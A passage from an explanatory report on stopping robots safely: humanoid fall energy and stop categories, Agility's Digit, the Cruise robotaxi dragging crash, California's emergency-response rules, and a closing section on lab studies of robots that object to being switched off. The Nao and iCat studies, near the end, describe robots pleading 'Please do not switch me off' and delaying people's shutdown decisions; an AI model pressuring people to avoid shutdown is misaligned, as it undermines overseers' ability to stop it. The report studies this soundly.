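A lighter robot of the same height lands just as fast, because mass cancels out of the calculation. A ball dropped from 1.7 m would reach only 5.8 m/s. The head of the rod hits like a 23 kg weight, a third of the robot's mass, dropped from about 2.5 m.

A standing adult would take only part of the fall's energy. If she is 1 m away, the robot's head reaches her at chest height when the robot has tipped by 36°. At that point the head is moving at about 3 m/s and the robot has about 110 J of kinetic energy. A worker kneeling to pick up a box, or a child on the floor, could take most of the 580 J.

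A bystander has little time to get out of the way. From a lean of 5°, the rod takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. If she needs one second to notice the fall, she has 0.2 seconds left, enough to move about 30 cm at walking pace.

When a robot's joints go limp, its knees and hips fold and its body drops largely onto its own legs. The fall releases about as much energy as a rigid fall, since the centre of mass still ends up near the floor, but the robot loses it in several smaller impacts and in gearbox friction. Hips that fell freely from 0.85 m would land at about 4 m/s. A folded robot also covers less floor than one that topples like a rod. But the direction of its fall is harder to predict, and a closing knee can crush a hand.

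### Slowing the joints without power

A humanoid robot can topple like a rigid rod if its joints lock, and it collapses if they go limp. Damped joints are a compromise that lets the legs give way slowly.

An electric motor can provide the damping. If a relay connects the motor's windings to each other, the turning motor generates a current that resists its own movement. The relay can be one that closes when it loses power, so the damping needs no software, sensor or battery. Safe torque off alone doesn't guarantee this effect, because it only blocks the transistors that drive the motor.

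For example, a knee motor might produce 0.1 newton metres per ampere, have a winding resistance of 0.1 ohms and drive the joint through a 30:1 gearbox. Its damping at the knee would be (0.1 × 30)² / 0.1 = 90 newton metres for each radian per second. If the robot's weight put 70 newton metres on the knee, the knee would bend at about 0.8 radians per second, or 45° per second. At that speed, the robot would take around two seconds to sink into a deep crouch, instead of a fraction of a second.

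But damping doesn't balance the robot, so it may tip forward as it sinks. If the damping is very strong, the robot tips over almost like the rod. The emergency button on Rainbow Robotics' four-legged robot also makes the joints resist movement, but a robot standing on four legs is much less likely to tip over than one standing on two.

### Kneeling before the power goes off

Another option is a category 1 stop that first moves the robot into a pose it can hold without power, much as Spot sits before its motors switch off. A pose's stability depends on its support area, the patch of floor enclosed by the robot's points of contact. A rigid body tips once its centre of mass moves past the edge of that area. With plausible dimensions, stability differs greatly between poses.

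| Pose | Distance from centre to edge of support | Height of centre of mass | Lean at which it tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on two feet | 10 cm | 85 cm | 7° |
| Kneeling | 20 cm | 50 cm | 22° |
| Standing on a wheeled base | 30 cm | 50 cm | 31° |

Getting lower helps even if the robot then falls. At half its height, the rod releases half the energy, 290 J, but its head still lands at 5 m/s because speed falls only with the square root of height. A crouching robot should therefore keep its power on until it is resting on the floor.

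Agility Robotics, an American company, has revised the emergency stop several times on Digit, its humanoid robot that carries boxes in warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell when radio communication with the controller failed. The same fault would only have halted a factory arm.

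Agility then moved the safety computer onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, which is also triggered by a loss of communication. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over. A March 2025 Agility press release also lists emergency stops on the robot and on a wireless pendant. Even so, the company says it has kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers.

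If the robot is already falling, its fallback is to brace itself. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Flaig in *‘It’s a major inflection point for humanity’* that Digit normally puts its arms out, catches itself and gets up again. The arms need power to do this, so a category 0 stop during a fall would prevent the robot from bracing and make the landing harder.

### A robot that sits down when people come close

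Agility unveiled the fifth generation, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It is meant to work without a fence. The robot uses cameras or similar sensors to detect people, and it moves away, stands still or sits down depending on how close they are. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

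A humanoid that is sitting when it loses power would do much less harm to somebody walking past. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives Digit 5's weight as 128.8 kg and its height as 1.8 m. Treated as a rigid rod, it would release about 1,140 J in a fall, nearly twice as much as the 70 kg robot. If sitting halves its height, that drops to about 570 J, and the robot also becomes harder to tip over.

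Sitting down is closer to a protective stop than an emergency stop, since the robot's own sensors trigger it. It doesn't protect a worker the sensors miss, so she still needs a button. It also replaces one kind of stop with several. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the company wants to avoid having the robot suddenly switch off and need a restart. Avoiding restarts is convenient for the warehouse, but if the robot can stand up again by itself, its sensors must also detect anyone still crouching behind it.

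In 2025, Agility's Melonee Wise told an audience that no humanoids were "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people as long as robot and person don't handle the same object, according to Tech Briefs (2025). She also complained that the industry lacked even a basic red button that stops a robot.

So far, the claim that Digit 5 changes this comes from its maker, Agility. Pras Velagapudi, the company's technology chief, would not tell reporters exactly which sensors the robot uses, and said the company is still building its safety case. InfoCity reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, but if they spent those hours behind barriers, the total is weak evidence about whether it is safe to stand next to one.

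### A wider base or an empty floor

A humanoid upper body on a wide, wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it stays upright without power on level ground. It can therefore use a category 0 stop, but it can't climb stairs and needs wider aisles.

A robot on a stable wheeled base can still tip over if it brakes too hard. With the dimensions in the table, it tips at a deceleration of about 5.9 m/s². Holding a heavy box at arm's length lowers this to 2.5 m/s² if the box raises the robot's centre of mass to 80 cm and moves it 10 cm forward. A robot that balances on two wheels still falls when its power is cut, because it needs its motors to stay upright, as a walking robot does.

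Keeping people out of reach works with any design. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction it is moving. For the 1.7 m robot, the zone covers about 9 square metres before it is stretched. Prather and Keller also want the robot to stand so that it would fall away from a person if it lost power.

The zone has to be larger when the robot and the person are both moving. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while it approaches her at 1 metre per second, and the robot needs 1.5 seconds to detect her and kneel. The gap between them could shrink by up to 3.9 m in that time. To keep her outside the 1.7 m circle until it is down, the robot has to react when she is 5.6 m away. Many warehouse aisles don't allow that much distance at a corner.

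Barriers have to allow for the fall too. *Meet your robotic coworker*, a McKinsey interview about Agility's robots, describes barriers that are about waist high. A robot standing right behind one could fall partly over it.

Prather and Keller also list overhead gantries, airbags, soft contact points and a low centre of gravity. A gantry with a tether catches the robot whatever its software is doing, but only under the gantry. Padding reduces the force of an impact by lengthening the stopping distance. Bringing 580 J to rest over 2 cm takes an average force of 29,000 newtons. Over 10 cm it takes 5,800 newtons, which is still dangerous, so soft covers can't replace the other measures. Yet according to the report, all but two makers cover their humanoids in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

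### Which parts of a controlled descent can be independent

Safety engineers disagree about how far to trust a controlled descent. It avoids the fall but, like Spot when it sits, the robot depends on motors, sensors and software that may have failed. Cutting the power stops the robot even if they have, but it also causes a fall when the robot could have lowered itself safely.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues for robots that slow down, reroute or pause in proportion to the danger, instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. Weißhardt, Fröhlich and Feher go further in *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, proposing a separate safety system that keeps stabilizing the robot even if the main AI malfunctions or the power fails. The paper describes a product, Positron, so these are a vendor's claims.

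The disagreement gets smaller if one asks about each part of the stop separately.

| Part | Can it be separate from the motion software? | Can engineers give it a safety rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Button, radio receiver, timer and power switch | Yes | Yes, much as on a factory arm |
| Joint and tilt sensors | Yes, with certified or duplicate sensors | Yes |
| Kneeling routine | Yes, if a safety computer runs its own simple version | Only partly, since success depends on pose, load and floor |
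| Leg motors and gearboxes | No, because any descent uses the same legs | Yes for breakdowns, but there are no spare legs |
| Detecting people | Largely, on a dedicated computer | Hard, because the software has to recognize people it has never seen |

Reserve power is a minor obstacle. If the robot draws 1,000 watts while it kneels for two seconds, it uses 2,000 J, or roughly half a watt-hour, which a very small second battery could supply.

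The kneeling routine is the hardest part to assess. Prather and Keller explain that performance levels suit parts that break at some rate per hour. A robot kneeling on a wet floor can slip and fall even if every component works. The report recommends borrowing from self-driving vehicles, where engineers also analyse situations the system can't handle even though nothing has broken. It notes that there is no standard test yet for the balancing functions that a humanoid's safety would depend on.

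A safety computer can either supervise the robot's descent or control it. Supervising is simpler: the motion software lowers the robot while the safety computer checks, for example, that the trunk stays within 15° of vertical and the hips keep sinking. If either check fails, the safety computer cuts the power and the robot falls from its current position. Alternatively, the safety computer can take over the legs and run its own lowering routine, which works even if the motion software crashes. But this requires certifying a program that balances a walking machine, and its makers would have to keep it simple enough to test.

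More supervision also creates more chances for false alarms. Digit suddenly collapsed during a public demonstration in Chicago. Hurst told Flaig that a software bug had caused the safety system to report an anomaly that did not exist and switch off all the power electronics. He stressed that the hardware and software were prototypes, and that engineers fixed the bug a week later.

A false alarm on a factory arm interrupts production for a few minutes, but one that cuts the power to a standing humanoid makes it fall. Performance levels don't measure how often false alarms happen, so makers of humanoids should also publish how often one cuts the power.

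### Should the power go off after a delay regardless?

A fixed delay combines both approaches. When somebody presses the button, the robot has, for example, two seconds to kneel. A hardware timer, which the motion software can't extend, then cuts the power whether or not the robot has finished.

Suppose people press the button on standing robots 100 times. In 90 cases the software works, and kneeling succeeds 98% of the time. In the other 10 the software is at fault, and the robot keeps moving out of control until the timer cuts the power and it falls. The delayed cut leads to about 12 falls, compared with 100 for an immediate cut. The delay therefore avoids about 88 falls but adds ten episodes of uncontrolled motion, each lasting up to two seconds. The immediate cut is better only if one of those episodes does at least about nine times as much harm as a fall.

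These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the share of presses caused by faulty software. If it were half, the delay would avoid 49 falls and add 50 episodes, and the two designs would be about even. Nobody has published how often people stop humanoids because the software has gone wrong. A robot swinging a 20 kg box beside somebody's head might also do far more harm in two seconds than by falling.

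Still, a delayed cut seems right for most industrial humanoids. Without it, the stop might never finish, since software that fails to make the robot kneel may also fail to report the failure. The safety computer can shorten the delay when the robot moves faster than a descent requires, and skip it when the robot is already on the floor. There should be only one button, and the safety computer should choose between an immediate and a delayed cut, so that the person pressing the button doesn't have to work out which is safer.

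Some future tasks will need an exception. Prather and Keller mention robots that help elderly people out of bed. If the power goes off after two seconds while the robot is holding someone, both may fall. Such a robot shouldn't lift people until it has brakes or a mechanical support that holds the load without power. European Union law also makes some exceptions where a stop would add risk.

### The robot on the floor in Beijing

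In August 2026, a humanoid robot malfunctioned during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. A video shows it lying on the exhibition floor and repeatedly moving its arms and legs while staff try to intervene (Pulse Nigeria, *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference*, 2026).

The cause is much less certain. Pulse Nigeria writes that the robot "reportedly" lost its connection to the remote control and that this made it behave unpredictably. The article doesn't name the manufacturer or quote an official statement. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard makes the same claim about the lost connection in a post dated 20 August and adds that operators struggled to shut the robot down.

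If the connection did fail, the robot should have stopped by itself. Spot, for example, turns off its motors about eight seconds after it loses contact. Either this robot had no loss-of-signal stop, or the stop had a long delay or failed. But the video would look much the same if the connection had held. The robot might have been repeating its routine for getting up, or its balancing software might have been reacting to a tilt that it couldn't correct from the floor. The footage also doesn't establish whether the robot had an emergency stop button or whether anyone pressed it.

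Whatever the cause, cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) was the right response, because the robot was already lying down and couldn't fall. Staff holding a safety-rated radio stop would have had no trade-off to consider. To press a button on the robot's back, they would have had to reach past its kicking legs, and they couldn't have reached the button at all if the robot was lying on it. A hardware timer that started when the link dropped would have ended the thrashing without anyone approaching the robot.

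People naturally approach a fallen robot to help it up or switch it off, and a robot that gets up by itself could hit them. It would be safer for it to stay on the floor until somebody has checked that the space around it is clear and allowed it to stand.

### ISO 25785-1, the planned standard

ISO is writing a safety standard for this kind of machine, ISO 25785-1, to fill a gap left by existing standards. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a page on the original proposal by the British standards body BSI, the standard for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover factories.

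The document was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from the Serbian standards body, ISS. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which ISO listed at stage 30.20, meaning that the committee's members had begun to comment on the text. TecnoAndroid described it as still under committee review in September, with a vote by ISO's member countries to follow. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*.

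On that schedule, the standard would appear around the middle of 2028. Agility plans to sell Digit 5 to early customers in the first half of 2027 and make it generally available by the end of that year, so the first buyers will have to judge its stop without a finished standard. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard.

The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have two legs, four legs or wheels, so the draft covers both Digit and Spot. "Industrial" means that the robots work in places that keep the public out or restrict their access. A second part will cover how to integrate these robots into a particular workplace. A humanoid on a base that is stable without power falls under another ISO draft, which excludes actively balanced machines.

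The draft excludes robots used outside industry, and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It probably would not have covered the demonstration in Beijing, which took place at a public exhibition, and it does not cover humanoids in homes. An existing standard for personal care robots requires designers to minimize the risk of falling over, but Prather and Keller note that it refers to stability tests for wheelchairs, which don't take steps.

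The study group hopes that future standards will set measurable limits. In one proposed test, testers would push a robot over and record the impact forces and its final pose. In another, they would check whether a robot can fall in a chosen direction, away from a person. According to the report, a robot might pass every test and still fall at work, because testers can't try every combination of task, load and floor.

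Research on the subject is growing. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most deal with physical safety, including how to handle hardware failures and falls. Fewer look at standards, which, according to the review, lag behind the technology.

### The lawsuit over Figure AI's emergency stop

Without a dedicated standard, much depends on how seriously each company takes its emergency stop. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his central claim, that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

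Part of the case concerns the emergency stop. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, Gruendel recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency stop system, and warned about the end of its certification work. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, also reports the allegation that employees stood close to the robots without reliable emergency stop controls. According to the complaint, Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, citing a change in direction.

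Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early October 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

Even if Gruendel is right about the certification, Figure's robots may still have had a stop button. Certification means an outside body has checked the design, including how often the stop may fail and whether a single fault can disable it. An uncertified button may work every time someone tries it in the laboratory. For a humanoid, a certifier would also have to check what happens in the second after someone presses the button, and ISO's committee has yet to agree on how to test that.

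## Robotaxis: stopping a car from inside, from the street and from a control room

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Unlike a humanoid, it stays upright when it loses power, but it may stop on a tram line, across a fire station's exit or on top of a person. Its makers therefore program it to look for a better place to stop. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi kept moving to find a better place to stop while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

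### Nine seconds on 5th Street

The car belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. At about 9:29 pm it crossed Market Street next to a Nissan with a human driver. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

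Cruise (2024) published its lawyers' report on the crash and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the timelines in the two documents. The times below count from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 m from the point where it will hit her |
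| −0.25 s | The car sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | The car detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
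| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car could have avoided her only by commanding the brakes as soon as she landed, but it did so half a second later. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical of the car because it sped up while she was crossing its own lane and did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan, even though the paths it predicted for them were consistent with one.

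The car's movement after its first stop is harder to defend. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian roughly 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software selected a type of stop based on what the car had hit and which part of the car was hit. The right response to a serious frontal impact like this one was an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was. For a side impact, the software selected an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the edge of the road, away from traffic.

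The software made this choice because it had the pedestrian's position wrong. Just before the impact, the car's body hid all but one of her raised legs from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. Its trouble recognizing her did not affect the choice, because after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person.

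A second mistake then set the car in motion. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not classify its position as an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed put despite the first mistake.

The software never detected that somebody was underneath the car. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software misdiagnosed as a fault in the car. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the car slowed gradually, over three seconds. Without the wheel problem, the car might have kept driving for up to 30 m to find a place to stop.

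Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a safety computer that checked only for crashed programs and broken sensors would not have kept the car from driving on. The same software issued the competing commands to stop and to move to a safer place. Unlike an emergency stop on a factory arm, the Cruise car's first stop lasted only until the software commanded the car to move again. A simple latch that kept the car still after any collision with a possible person until a human released it would have prevented the dragging, even with the same cameras and map.

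### What people could see and do

Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona who apparently received video and sound with a slight delay. According to Cruise's notes from later interviews, one saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

Cruise's remote staff were too late to prevent the car from moving. Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave their first input only after it had stopped. If a remote worker had connected after 5 seconds, taken 1.5 seconds to understand the scene and press a button, and lost another half-second to video and command delays, the car would have received the command at 7 seconds, more than a second after it had begun to stop by itself.

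While preparing for a meeting with the federal regulator, a Cruise manager had proposed a different explanation, that remote staff had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which the car was allowed to pull over. But the car was already moving when the staff connected, so their classification could not have been the cause.

People on the street could do even less. Bystanders looked under the car and made phone calls, and one got through to the emergency services within about two minutes. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services. Police and firefighters arrived eight minutes after the crash, spoke to the remote staff through the car and asked them to keep it where it was. Until then, with no driver to brake, nobody beside the car could hold it still or know whether it would move again.

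Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff to confirm that it could move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) repeats the argument and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have avoided the dragging. A waiting car can block traffic, and Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers had this in mind, since the public had criticized the company for it. But a collision with something the car classifies as a person is rare and easy to define, and blocking traffic for a minute is acceptable in that case. Koopman's reconstruction depends on documents that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, and he advises readers to assume that these documents put the company in the best possible light.

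Cruise also had to decide whether to stop the rest of its cars, which ran the same software. On 3 October, its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October because of the car's behaviour and because Cruise had not told the agency about the second movement. In November, the company recalled 950 vehicles. The executives who could have stopped the fleet on the first day also had the most to lose from stopping it, which is a good reason to give a regulator that power too.

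### The minimal risk condition

The Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the state an automated car is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman, following SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, it need not be the condition with the least risk, and a car that has stopped on top of a pedestrian meets the definition.

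Where a car stops depends partly on what still works. Cruise's own scale of faults shows how the choice narrows.

| State of the car | What it does |
|---|---|
| A malfunction that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

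This order is sensible, because a car that can no longer detect its surroundings shouldn't drive on to find a parking space. But it means the worst faults leave the car in the most exposed position. Exponent cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who comes up behind a stationary robotaxi, takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 38 m to stop from 40 km/h and 144 m from 105 km/h. If the robotaxi is just past a bend, the driver may not be able to see it from 144 m away.

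A stationary car can also block an ambulance. So moving out of the lane is often right, and a rule that every automated car must freeze at the first sign of trouble would itself cause crashes. Koopman would allow the move only if the car has first located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. If it can't, it should stay where it is and switch on its hazard lights.

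### Five ways to stop a robotaxi

A passenger in a Waymo car can press a "pull over" button in the app or on the car's screen. The car then looks for a suitable place and parks, so the button works only as well as the driving software does. It is useful for ending a trip early, for example if the passenger feels sick, but it triggers a normal stop rather than an emergency stop.

The other routes involve another person. In the table, the 30 seconds are a legal limit in California, and the remaining times are estimates.

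| Who stops the car | Does the command pass through the driving software? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger, with the "pull over" button | Yes, because the software chooses the place and drives there | Seconds to minutes, depending on traffic and free kerb |
| Passenger, by calling support | Usually, because the employee can at best ask the car to pull over | As above, plus the wait and the conversation |
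| Remote staff | Usually, because a computer in the car has to receive and carry out the command | A few seconds if somebody is already watching that car |
| Police or fire crew | By voice link, as for remote staff; with a manual override, not necessarily | Up to 30 seconds for an answer; seconds for somebody already at the controls |
| Safety monitor at the wheel | No, if the brake pedal works as in an ordinary car | About 3 seconds from 30 km/h |

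The last figure combines two Exponent figures. Most drivers respond to an obvious hazard within 1.5 seconds, and braking from about 30 km/h takes a little over one second more. A monitor with a foot near the pedal is therefore by far the quickest of the five, and the only one whose stop path is clearly independent. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, however, its monitors sat in the front passenger seat, away from the pedals. A monitor there has to use a button or a screen, and whether that works during a software crash depends on how Tesla has wired it.

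Calling support can be the weakest way to stop a robotaxi. In December 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to an airport in Arizona when his Waymo began circling a car park. In the video he made, he tells a support employee that he has a flight to catch and can't get out, and she replies that she can't control the car. She tried to help him through the app instead. Waymo later said that the loops had delayed him by about five minutes and that it had fixed the problem.

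Johns was in no danger, but the same conversation would have been useless in a car heading into floodwater. A support call is a way to stop the car only if the agent can stop it or immediately reach somebody who can. Support staff should at least have their own stop command, even if they are not allowed to steer.

Operators have a fair reason not to give passengers a button that brakes the car immediately. A drunk passenger or a child, like the toddler in the off-switch game, could press it on a motorway. A reasonable compromise would be a button that brings the car to a controlled stop in its lane at low speed, sends it to the nearest shoulder at high speed, and connects the passenger to remote staff in either case. To count as an emergency stop, the button would also have to latch, and it should work even if the main driving software fails.

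### California's rules for police and fire crews

California has since given emergency responders a right to reach someone who can hold a car still. AB 1777, which became law on 27 September 2024 according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code, effective 1 July 2026. The DMV's detailed regulations followed on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some applied immediately, but those on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

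The text of the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers cars that operate without a human operator on board. Their manufacturers have the following duties:

- **Telephone:** A remote human operator must answer the emergency line within 30 seconds whenever a car is on a public road.
- **Voice link in the car:** A responder near the car must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of asking for one.
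- **Control:** The remote operator must be able to immobilize the car, let the responder move it, or move it as the responder directs.
- **Manual override:** If a car has a system that lets someone on the spot move it, police and firefighters must have access to it and training in its use.
- **Clearing an area:** Within two minutes of an emergency message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

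The 30-second limit covers the time until somebody answers, not the time until the car stops. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 250 m in 30 seconds. The whole Cruise crash lasted less than 10 seconds, so the rule would not have prevented the dragging. It would have helped afterwards, when rescuers were working beside a car that might have moved again.

Only officials such as dispatchers, police officers and firefighters are entitled to a quick answer from the manufacturer. A passer-by who sees somebody under a car has to call the emergency services, whose dispatcher can then call the manufacturer. Even if both calls go smoothly, that probably takes a minute or more. An outside button that only kept a stationary car from moving would be much faster. Pranksters would press it, but a stationary car can usually wait while remote staff check the cameras.

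The statute also doesn't specify which systems the command to immobilize a car must pass through. A manufacturer could apparently comply by having the driving software receive and carry out the command, but this method would fail if the software did. A manual override is more likely to stop the car independently of that software, but the statute only gives responders access to an override if the car has one.

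The order to clear an area is defined by the manufacturer's duty to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it, which is weaker than the California DMV's description of a zone that no driverless car may enter and that any car already inside must leave. *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), a January draft, shows the agency moving away from a definition under which driverless operation in the area "is prohibited". The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that commenters had objected that its wording went further than the statute. A car that receives the instruction but gets stuck on its way out is still in the firefighters' way, although the DMV may restrict or suspend a permit if cars violate the order.

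The new regulations should also produce better data. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that applies to deploy driverless cars must report every time one of its vehicles became immobilized in the previous 12 months. But the same document defines the mandatory data recorder as a device that stores the 30 seconds before a collision, and the most important seven seconds in the Cruise crash came after the collision.

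Lawmakers have considered going further with SB 1246, a bill that would require a manual override in every commercial driverless car and let tow operators use it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Companies would have to move a car that obstructs traffic within 5 minutes if it can drive, or within 30 minutes if it needs staff or a tow truck. Another Assembly analysis describes a duty to send local technicians at once and to warn cities immediately of a fleet-wide failure.

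### When the whole fleet stopped: the power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at the dark junctions and stayed there with their hazard lights on, while other drivers tried to get round them.

None of these cars had hit anybody. According to Waymo, they were designed to treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, as California requires of human drivers. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car first sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at the same time that they piled up.

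A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests a minute come in and nobody waits. Then the lights go out, and 400 cars ask within five minutes. The staff answer 200 of them in that time, and the last car in the queue waits another five minutes in the middle of a junction. If it asks again at the next dark light, the queue never clears. (These numbers are invented.)

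Police and parking officers directed traffic at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service, instructed its cars to pull over and park at the kerb instead of stopping in the lane, and brought them back to their depots in groups. Pulling over was the right manoeuvre here, although the same manoeuvre had injured the pedestrian in 2023.

How long a robotaxi should wait for a human depends on whether somebody may be touching the car. After a possible collision with a person, it should wait as long as it takes, as the Cruise car should have done. At a dark traffic light, where the Waymo cars waited too long, it can safely have a time limit, perhaps 30 seconds, after which it takes its turn or pulls over. Waymo announced a change in this direction, saying it would send its cars information about power cuts in their area so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

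A company that hires enough remote workers for an average day will also have too few on a day when every car needs one. Likewise, a mobile connection with enough capacity for an average day will have too little on that day. If robotaxis halted wherever they lost contact, as Spot does, a network failure would cause a citywide traffic jam. Stopping every truck at once on a closed mine site mainly interrupts production, but stopping every robotaxi at once on city streets can also delay a fire engine.

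California's new rules would only partly help in another power cut. A dispatcher could order the fleet out of a district within two minutes, but a car waiting in a queue for permission to cross a junction might not be able to leave. A firefighter could move a car that has a manual override. If that takes two minutes per car, clearing 15 cars from the route to a fire would take half an hour.

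## Whether people press the button: robots that object and workers who hesitate

A stop button works only if someone decides to press it. A robot that pleads to stay on can delay that decision, and so can a supervisor who complains about lost production. Psychologists and engineers have studied pleading robots in lab experiments, and safety researchers have studied why workers hesitate to halt a job.

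### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and stuck to the task with others. An experimenter in another room secretly chose its replies.

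Each participant, alone with the robot, then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after the plea before first trying, compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot stayed silent.

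People hesitated longest, for an average of 14.4 seconds, when a robot that had been impersonal suddenly begged. When the robot had been sociable, they hesitated for an average of 6.2 seconds after its plea. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to cause the longest delays. They suspect that people needed time to make sense of the impersonal robot's sudden plea. But delays in the slowest group varied enormously, so a few very hesitant people may account for much of the difference.

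The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three took the announcement to mean they had a free choice, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier experiment with the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. The robot helped each participant play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes. Its suggestions were either good or poor, and it either asked politely to make them or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, every version of the robot begged to stay on.

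| Average time until the robot was off | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 s | 15.3 s |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 s | 11.8 s |

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Each group had only 8 or 11 members, and Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results with great care. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment can't show how much of the delay the begging caused.

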